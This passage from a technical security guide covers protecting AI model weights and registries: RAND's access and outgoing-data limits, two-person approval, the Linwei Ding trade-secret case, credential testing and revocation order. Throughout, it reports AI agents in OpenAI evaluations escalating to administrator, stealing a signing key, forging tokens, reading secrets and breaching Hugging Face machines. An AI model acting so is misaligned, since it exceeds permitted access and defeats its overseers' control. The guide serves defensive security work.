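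Such interfaces are easy to get wrong. If a function returns a single weight, an engineer can call it repeatedly until he has them all. RAND warns that he could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model and scores it with a formula of his choice. Even a sound interface lets customers train an imitation on the model's answers, so RAND recommends limiting how many requests one credential can make and watching for unusual patterns.

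Under RAND's more flexible arrangement, researchers can run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server sends out very little data. For work that needs unlimited output, RAND suggests an isolated room where the computers have no network connection and guards stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND considers the room promising but expensive and hard to extend to many people.

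RAND would let at most 100 people use the server with limited output, 50 use the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. These limits apply to people, but a researcher may now have several AI agents working for her. Her agents should share her data allowance, just as sub-agents should share their parent agent's.

### Two-person authorization and expiring access

Under two-person authorization, a system grants access to the weights only after someone other than the requester has approved it. The request should state which version the person needs, why, for how long and where any copy will go. The approver can then refuse a copy to an unfamiliar location even if the requester is senior and in a hurry. (Approving a release is a separate decision about which version may go into production.)

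RAND wants several people to approve each full copy of the weights, including an executive such as the chief information security officer. This is manageable because companies seldom need a new full copy, though they may need one when they open a data centre. RAND also wants at least two people to approve changes to the code that protects the weights. It warns against features that bypass the approval and against leaving direct access to the underlying files.

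People can't approve every read by a model server, since a busy service may start hundreds of servers a day. They can instead approve the server's code and settings, and the key service can refuse keys to any server that doesn't match. Changes to the list of approved code and settings then need two-person authorization, because anyone who could change the list alone could add their own server.

RAND also says nobody should have persistent access. Making access expire reduces the number of people whose logins would give a thief access on a given day, though it may not stop a thief who starts copying at once. If 50 researchers each need access on two of the 20 working days in a month, about five of them have it on an average day. A thief who steals one of the other 45 logins would have to request access, and a second person would see the request.

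### Limits on outgoing data

Large models are slow to copy if little data can leave the place where they run. The time needed is the file's size in bits divided by the permitted rate. For a file of 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits), with the thief using the full rate without a break:

- at 1 megabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days
- at 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

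A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the usual 16. Many large models also consist of parts that specialise in different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be dangerous if stolen. Together, these reductions would shrink a 1-terabyte file to about 63 gigabytes. RAND therefore advises assuming that the effective size is at most a tenth of the real one.

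| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |
| 1 gigabyte a month for each of 50 accounts, all used by the thief | 20 months | 2 months |
| 1 gigabyte a month for one account | 83 years | 8 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour for the whole server | 285 years | 29 years |

The last three limits use RAND's example figures but give very different protection. RAND suggests keeping total output below, say, 1% of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, the hourly limit allows about 0.35% a year, but 50 researchers using their full monthly allowances would reach 60%. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but a thief with a token-signing key might be able to use all 50 accounts.

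A limit of 1 megabit per second works only if somebody notices the theft in time, because a thief who goes unnoticed for a year could take 3.9 terabytes. An alarm on the total amount of data each identity sends over several months would catch a slow theft that never exceeds the daily limit.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to normal work. One difficulty is that a public service sends out a lot of text. If 10,000 people each receive 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the service sends 16 megabits per second. That is too much for a limit of 1 megabit per second, so the company needs a separate route for answers and a program that checks that only readable text leaves through it.

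The limits also do little to protect small models. A 500-megabyte fraud detector fits within one researcher's monthly allowance and takes 67 minutes to send at 1 megabit per second, so its owner has to rely on restricting who can read it.

Any limit has to cover indirect routes too. The OpenAI agents in July had no direct route to the internet but got out through the package store. On 19 July, other agents used stolen credentials to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. These direct internet traffic to a company's machines, so an identity that can create them may be able to open a route that nobody is measuring. OpenAI has since blocked workloads from creating internet-facing load balancers. It says it is also restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and adding alarms for unusual volumes of data.

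### The Google engineer who took trade secrets

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how these controls might work against an insider. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, evidence at his trial showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networks and software in Google's AI supercomputers, so he stole documents rather than weights. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

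A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge had thrown out part of the verdict. He dismissed the espionage counts because, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes him, the evidence didn't show that Ding "knew or intended" at the time to benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

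The table's judgements about which controls would have stopped Ding are an analysis of the reported facts, because the court only had to decide whether he was guilty. The judgements assume 100 kilobytes per page, which makes the whole theft about 200 megabytes.

| Control | Against the documents Ding took | If he had wanted a 1-terabyte weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer readers | Useful only if his job didn't require those documents | More useful, because fewer jobs require the file |
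| An interface that never returns the file | Impractical, because engineers have to read documents | Would have left him with nothing to upload |
| A second person's approval | Too slow for daily reading, but possible for the most sensitive documents | Practical, because full copies are rare |
| Expiring access | Little use, because he stayed at Google throughout and could have renewed it | Some use, if each renewal needed a reason |
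| A limit of 1 megabit per second | None, because the theft would have taken 27 minutes | 93 days, much less than the time he spent uploading |
| A block on uploads to personal accounts | Probably the most useful | Also useful, if it covered every route |

Ding uploaded the files to Google's own cloud, which Google's engineers presumably have good reasons to use. A rule that checked only the destination address might therefore have let the uploads through. To block them, the rule would also have had to check whether the account belonged to Google or to Ding.

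Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the material. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about the access, Google had a least-privilege problem, since any of those people could have stolen it too.

NDTV Profit also reports an allegation that Ding had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was working at the office while he was in China. Someone who lends a badge could also lend a hardware key, so an approver who speaks to the requester before allowing a full copy is harder to fool than a system that only checks whether two keys are present.

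### OpenAI's checkpoints and other developers' claims

OpenAI says that by 23 July, after that month's intrusion, it had shut down all workloads using the family of internal research models involved and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the intrusion, and of models derived from it. It also moved the family's checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at different stages of training) to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them.

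Rekeying encrypts the files under a new key, so someone who has only the old key can't open the newly encrypted files. It doesn't protect decrypted copies that someone has already taken, or old encrypted copies, which the old key still opens. OpenAI doesn't report that anyone stole these weights, so the measures seem mainly intended to stop people and programs inside the company from running the models again.

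OpenAI at first missed one checkpoint from the same family. It found the checkpoint, which had little traffic, on 29 July and shut it down six days after reporting that the family's workloads were closed. This is a good reason to keep the list of copies up to date before an incident.

Outsiders can verify only some of what developers say about their weights:

| Statement | Status | Outside evidence |
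|---|---|---|
| OpenAI locked down the weights and moved the checkpoints | OpenAI reports it as done | None that specifically covers weight storage |
| OpenAI is rekeying the checkpoints | Begun, with no completion reported | None |
| OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections | Partly done | None that tests the finished system |
| An engineer took confidential files from Google | Established at trial; appeal pending | Court evidence and a jury's verdict |

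OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it validate key findings about the incident. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour. None of this is a published audit of who can now open the checkpoints.

Companies' safety policies have promised to secure models in proportion to how dangerous they are. In 2024, RAND pointed to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, and wrote that such policies had not yet set out concrete security measures. A promise to protect a model from insiders is hard to judge without knowing how many people can copy the weights, whether each copy needs a second person's approval, and who outside the company has tested these protections.

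It is also unclear which of RAND's levels the developers have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier labs (the companies training the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) were between finishing SL2 and solidly reaching SL3. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. If she is right, many of these labs may not yet have all the controls that RAND recommends against insiders.

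### The cost to research

Researchers have good reason to object to these limits. RAND acknowledges that many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights, which breaks the SL3 rules. Even researchers who don't need the weights may need more data than the limits allow. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Saving all these numbers for a 1,000-token text takes 3.2 gigabytes, more than three times RAND's monthly allowance for one researcher.

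RAND proposes that researchers run their code on the protected server that holds the weights and take out only a graph or a table of results. This works well once they know what to look for, but less well when they are exploring and want to try an unfamiliar tool, because RAND also wants as little outside code as possible near the weights. An isolated room gives them more freedom, but they have to work inside it.

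The experts disagreed most about measures that would seriously reduce productivity. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless at most a few dozen people can access them, while others called that limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces would ease much of this conflict, because a researcher who can do her work through an interface doesn't need direct access.

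multipliercg reports that security teams at AI companies want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development. OpenAI says its earlier research controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Since the incident, it has accepted more delay. Each workload now needs its own clearance before the affected models can run again, with monitoring and restricted network access. Other research workloads are allowed to fetch live internet pages only on a case-by-case basis.

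Deleting forgotten copies, ending access that nobody uses and requiring a second approver for full copies would hardly affect most researchers' work. Limits on outgoing data are more disruptive, so a company could first record for a month how much data each project needs to take out. It could then set a low default limit and let a second person approve a larger amount for a particular experiment.

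## Testing the separation and revoking access after a compromise

Every control described so far depends on software to enforce it, and an administrator can't tell from the settings whether the software does, so an assessor has to test it. She can run the five tests below in order, with the one that interrupts a working job last.

### Attempting every forbidden action

The release permission table for the fraud detector has 49 cells, one for each combination of seven identities and seven actions. Thirty-six are marked "No", and the assessor should attempt each of those actions under the identity listed. Twelve more allow an action within a limit, such as uploading new versions without overwriting old ones, and she should try something just outside each limit. She should also try all seven actions with no credential. That makes 55 attempts for one model, which a script can repeat every night.

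The test should target a dummy model with exactly the same permissions as the real one, because some of the forbidden actions it attempts, including deletion, may succeed. The test script should present each identity's real credential from the machine where that identity normally works. Just before each attempt, it should use that credential to do something the identity is allowed to do. Otherwise, an expired credential would make every attempt fail, and the separation would appear to work perfectly.

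Reading the policy cannot replace these attempts, because the software may not enforce it. The Dutch government's cyber security centre reported that JFrog had fixed a flaw in Artifactory, the package store that OpenAI used (NCSC, 2026). Artifactory had not checked the scope of tokens, so attackers could raise their own permissions. An auditor who only read the tokens' scopes could have approved them as suitably narrow and missed the flaw.

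A passed test can also go out of date quickly. According to OpenAI, its rebuilt package store blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July 2026, but agents got through by another route about 35 hours later. The company warns that gaps can come from several unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security. This is a good reason to run the script every night instead of once a year.

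### Searching for indirect paths

For each refusal, the assessor looks for another way to get the same result. If the training job is not allowed to promote a model, she uses the inventory's graph to list the identities that are. She then tries to run code as one of them, read its secrets or change a file that it loads. She should also try overwriting the approved file in storage and restarting a server, to see whether the server rejects the replacement.

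She shouldn't stop at the first route she finds. HiddenLayer found that in less than nine hours of the July intrusion, the agent gained full control of Hugging Face machines by three independent routes, so closing one would have left two. At OpenAI, the network controls correctly refused an agent's connection to the internet on 9 July. A test of those controls alone would have passed, but the agent then went through the package store.

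This kind of search is tedious, and AI agents can do much of it. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to test its research environments regularly. A testing agent needs its own identity, a dummy target and a person who can stop it immediately, because the attack on Hugging Face also began as a security test.

No search can prove that a path doesn't exist. The record should therefore list the paths the tester tried and how long she spent, so that a reader can judge how thorough she was.

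### Tracing one production model

The assessor next picks a model that is answering requests and traces it back to the identities that released it:

1. She asks the server for the hash of the file it has loaded.
2. She finds the signature for that hash and the signing service's record of it.
3. She finds the approval of the same hash, the approver's name and the test results.
4. She finds the upload, the training run behind it, and whoever started the run or changed its code.
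5. She finds the promotion and the deployment job that carried it out.

The tester should trace one routine release and one emergency release, because people are more likely to have taken shortcuts in an emergency. Starting from the registry's own entry would miss a file that somebody had swapped in storage, although it would be easier.

The trace fails if it ends at an account shared by several people or jobs, or if the company has already deleted the relevant logs. GitGuardian cites a 2025 IBM report in which breaches that began with stolen credentials took up to 186 days to identify. A company that keeps its logs for 90 days could delete the most useful entries before its investigation begins.

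### Planting decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a working token that no person or job has any reason to use. The assessor leaves copies where a thief would look, such as a training job's settings or a research notebook. The token should give access to nothing of value, and any use of it should alert someone.

Most other alerts depend on knowing what normal use is. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, recommends alerts for an access token used from several addresses and for rapid reading of many secrets. The first alert is useless for a token that 48 jobs share, because that token is used from many addresses every day. A decoy has no normal use, so an alert on it works even in a company that has not finished separating its credentials.

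To test the alert, a colleague can use the decoy from an unfamiliar address on a Saturday night and record when somebody responds. The agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The test should also cover what the responder does, since OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI now expects staff paged by the system that monitors its models' reasoning to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also adding decoys.

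An untouched decoy is weak evidence of safety, because a thief who already has a token for the model he wants has no reason to try another.

### Timing a revocation

For the last test, the administrator revokes a credential that a job is using. A small program makes a harmless request with the same credential every ten seconds, and the log shows how long the registry kept accepting it. She should repeat the test for every kind of credential, because products differ in unexpected ways.

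According to JFrog's *Access Tokens*, Artifactory doesn't let anyone revoke a token with a lifetime of less than six hours unless an administrator has changed the default. A company that has moved to one-hour tokens may therefore have to wait for a stolen one to expire. That wait may be acceptable for a one-hour token, but probably not for one that lasts five hours.

With another value of the same setting, administrators cannot revoke any token that has an expiry date. JFrog's *How to troubleshoot “Failed to revoke tokens”* is for administrators who discover this when a revocation fails. A company with several Artifactory servers also has to know which one issued the token, because only that server can revoke it unless the company has linked its servers under JFrog's most expensive kind of licence, according to JFrog's *View and Revoke Tokens*. Both problems are easier to sort out before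 a theft than during one.

Revoking a credential can also leave other credentials created with it working. GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization* warns that SSH login keys created by a token keep working after an administrator revokes that token. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* says that a member whose token an administrator has revoked gets an error stating that the token can no longer access the organisation's resources. The error helps a tester distinguish a revocation from a network fault, but it mentions only the organisation, so the tester should check whether the token still opens the member's own models.

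### Four measures

Four figures make it possible to compare one assessment with the next:

- refusals held = forbidden attempts that failed ÷ forbidden attempts made
- permissions used = granted permissions used in the last 90 days ÷ granted permissions
- attributable entries = log entries that lead to one person, agent or job ÷ all log entries
- cut-off time = time of the last accepted use − time of detection

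The access controls have to refuse all 55 forbidden attempts. Refusing 54 would give a score of 98%, but the one that succeeded might be the training job's attempt to sign its own model.

The share of permissions used has no such target. When all 48 jobs at the eight-team company could write to all 40 models, but only the publishing job of each model's own team did so, 40 of the 1,920 permissions were used, or about 2%. Removing the other 1,880 raises the share to 100% if every model gets a new version within the 90 days. A lower share may only mean that some models change once a year, so the owner of each unused permission should give a reason for keeping it. Hugging Face saves some of this work by showing administrators how members use their tokens and which tokens are too broad.

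The share of attributable entries can be misleading because reads outnumber all other actions. Suppose a registry records a million reads, each under the right job's name, and 20 promotions under a shared account. The share is 99.998%, even though the entries don't show who made any of the promotions. An assessor should calculate the share separately for each action. An entry counts as attributable if it names an agent and the person it acted for, but not if it names only a shared account.

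The measured time to revoke access depends on the starting point, which should be the first alert, even if nobody understood it at the time. By that rule, OpenAI took about eight days to end the agents' access to the first store, from the alert on 27 June until it took the store offline on 5 July. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog claims that OpenAI had a fully patched system "less than two days after the first security event". But agents first used a flaw in Artifactory to become administrators on 26 June, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, so the claim can be true only if "first" means some later event.

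### The order of revocation

Before revoking anything, responders should copy the logs and the affected storage to a place that no workload can read. OpenAI did this with an outside account that the agents had used, and found Hugging Face's credentials among the saved files. Then the order is:

1. Stop issuing tokens. An intruder who can still obtain new ones will replace each token that responders revoke.
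2. Replace the token-signing keys and make every service reject the old ones. Someone who has copied a key can write tokens without the issuer.
3. Revoke the remaining tokens and sessions. New signing keys don't affect passwords, stored cloud keys or logins that are already open.
4. Remove the accounts, trust rules and permissions that the intruder created. He could create them again if he still had an administrator's token.
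5. Rebuild the machines he reached, and give them new credentials only afterwards. A hidden program on an old machine would read the new credentials as they arrived.
6. Compare every artifact with hashes recorded before the intrusion. If the intruder still had access, he could alter a file after the check.

(If a thief is copying weights at that moment, cutting the server's outgoing connections comes before all of this.)

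To stop new credentials from being issued, responders also need to revoke refresh tokens, which many services give to long-running programs. JFrog's *Generate Refreshable Tokens* explains that a refresh token produces a new access token with the same privileges as the old one. Revoking only the access token therefore does little to stop an attacker who also has the refresh token.

When a company stops issuing tokens for its registry, model servers that have already loaded their weights can keep answering requests, so the pause is less disruptive than companies may fear. But releases and new training runs have to wait, and a server that restarts can't fetch its model, so the pause should be short.

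Replacing a signing key is more disruptive because it invalidates legitimate tokens too, but some products offer no alternative. NetApp's *Revoke access tokens* describes a storage system that keeps no record of the tokens it has issued, so an administrator can only revoke them all at once, by replacing the keys. In a routine replacement, services often accept both the old and new keys for a while so that nothing breaks, but after a theft, that overlap lets the thief keep their access.

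Some of the tokens and sessions in the third step will be more urgent to revoke than others. HiddenLayer found that the credentials the agents left in public view during the July intrusion included an Amazon session that expired about six hours after it began and a database credential that never expires. A responder with time for only one should change the database credential, unless the session gives access to something much more valuable.

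### How a shared credential delays revocation

Suppose a thief steals the write token that all 48 jobs share. If the administrator revokes it at once, every job stops. If she first gives each job a replacement, at ten minutes per job, the thief keeps his access for eight hours. With one credential per job, she would revoke one token and interrupt one job. Waiting for the shared token to expire is rarely practical, because an Artifactory token usually lasts a year, according to JFrog's *Access Token Management*.

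If each job has its own token under one shared account, the administrator can revoke a single token, but only if she knows which one leaked. Often she knows only the account, because the log records the account name. Mansharof (2026), in *How to Revoke All Access Tokens for a Specific User in Artifactory*, tells administrators to retrieve all the tokens, pick out those that belong to the user and revoke them. If 48 jobs run under the shared account, revoking all its tokens stops every one of them.

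Replacing the token with another shared one may not even lock out the thief. If he controls one of the 48 jobs, he can read the new token when that job receives it. The administrator would have to find the compromised job first, and she can't identify it from the log because all the jobs have the same name there.

### OpenAI's clean-up

OpenAI had to clean up its package store twice. Its report says responders opened a security incident on the evening of 5 July and had a rebuilt store running less than six hours later. On 5 and 6 July, they revoked the agents' credentials and withdrew a shared credential from new research workloads. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

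The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the rebuilt store still gave tokens to anonymous callers. The seven attempts made without a credential before the evaluations resumed might have revealed this if one had been a request for a token.

Agents stole the rebuilt store's token-signing key on 13 July, and OpenAI did not notice at the time. The agents left key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the store that anyone could read without logging in. Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation, running a different model, found the key material. The store accepted a new administrator token made with the old key.

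OpenAI points out that the agents didn't need to keep a hidden program running, because they could create new administrator credentials whenever they wanted. Rebuilding the machines and restoring the old key would therefore have left the agents with the same access, which is the reason to replace keys before machines. Replacing the key every day would have made the leftover copy useless by 19 July, but it wouldn't have stopped an agent that could still exploit the original flaw to steal each new key.

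An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43 agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud, and at 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37 and deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning. OpenAI doesn't say when access was last accepted, but agents still had administrator access to the store 4 hours 45 minutes after the alert. The new account could have worked for up to 12 hours 52 minutes after the alert.

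In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and shut down six of the agents' pods. OpenAI's published timeline records the creation of only three administrator accounts. Responders working only from such a list would have missed most of the 22, so it is better to compare all existing accounts with the inventory and investigate any that have no owner.

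OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. It doesn't say whether it replaced the signing key as a separate step or how many of the 956 secrets it has changed. It did block research workloads from using Artifactory and later removed the software from that environment, so an old key would no longer have given access to anything there.

The evidence for this clean-up comes from OpenAI alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered events from 26 June to 13 July, before the second clean-up began.

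### Hugging Face's clean-up

Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched, rebuilt the compromised machines and began replacing other secrets as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their tokens.

To find out which credentials the agents had touched, the company used AI models to analyse the log of their actions, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the log was full of attack commands. The company then switched to a model with public weights on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another company. A company that expects to do the same should choose and test such a model in advance.

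At least part of the credential replacement was quick. Hugging Face had already revoked the Hugging Face credentials OpenAI had found when OpenAI asked it to on 20 July, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI's own account puts the number of these credentials at two.

Hugging Face says it verified that its container images and packages were clean, but for the public models it hosts, it reports only that it found no evidence of tampering. The claims may differ because a company can compare its own packages with its own records, while the correct contents of a user's model are known mainly to the user. An owner who has kept signed hashes of her model can verify the model herself.

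### Acceptance checklist

An assessor can accept the separation for a model once she has seen the evidence in every row. A policy document or a screenshot of the settings is not enough for any row.

| Requirement | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Every identity that can reach the model has an owner | An inventory from the last three months that names a person for each identity, including those the cloud platform created |
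| No two jobs share a credential | A list that matches each credential to one job, and log entries that lead to one person, agent or job for every upload, approval, signature, promotion and deletion |
| Forbidden actions fail | A dated log of every attempt, including those with no credential, with a permitted action succeeding just before each one |
| Known indirect paths are closed | A list of the routes the tester tried, and a failed second attempt at each route that had worked |
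| The production model has a complete history | Records that link the hash on a running server to its training run, tests, approval, signature and promotion |
| Servers reject altered files | A server's log of refusing a dummy model that the tester changed in storage |
| Agents stay within their task | A refused request from an agent acting for someone who may only read, with both names in the log |
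| Nobody can copy sensitive weights alone | A refused request with one approval, and a granted one that names two people |
| Unused permissions have a reason | A 90-day report with the owner's explanation beside each unused permission |
| Theft of a credential raises an alarm | The times at which a tester used a decoy and a responder acted, including one test at a weekend |
| Revocation works | The time of revocation and of the last accepted request, for each kind of credential |
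| The company can replace its signing keys | A record of an exercise in which every service rejected a token made with the old key |
| The company can check its artifacts after an intrusion | A list of hashes under a different administrator from the registry's, and the result of a recent comparison |
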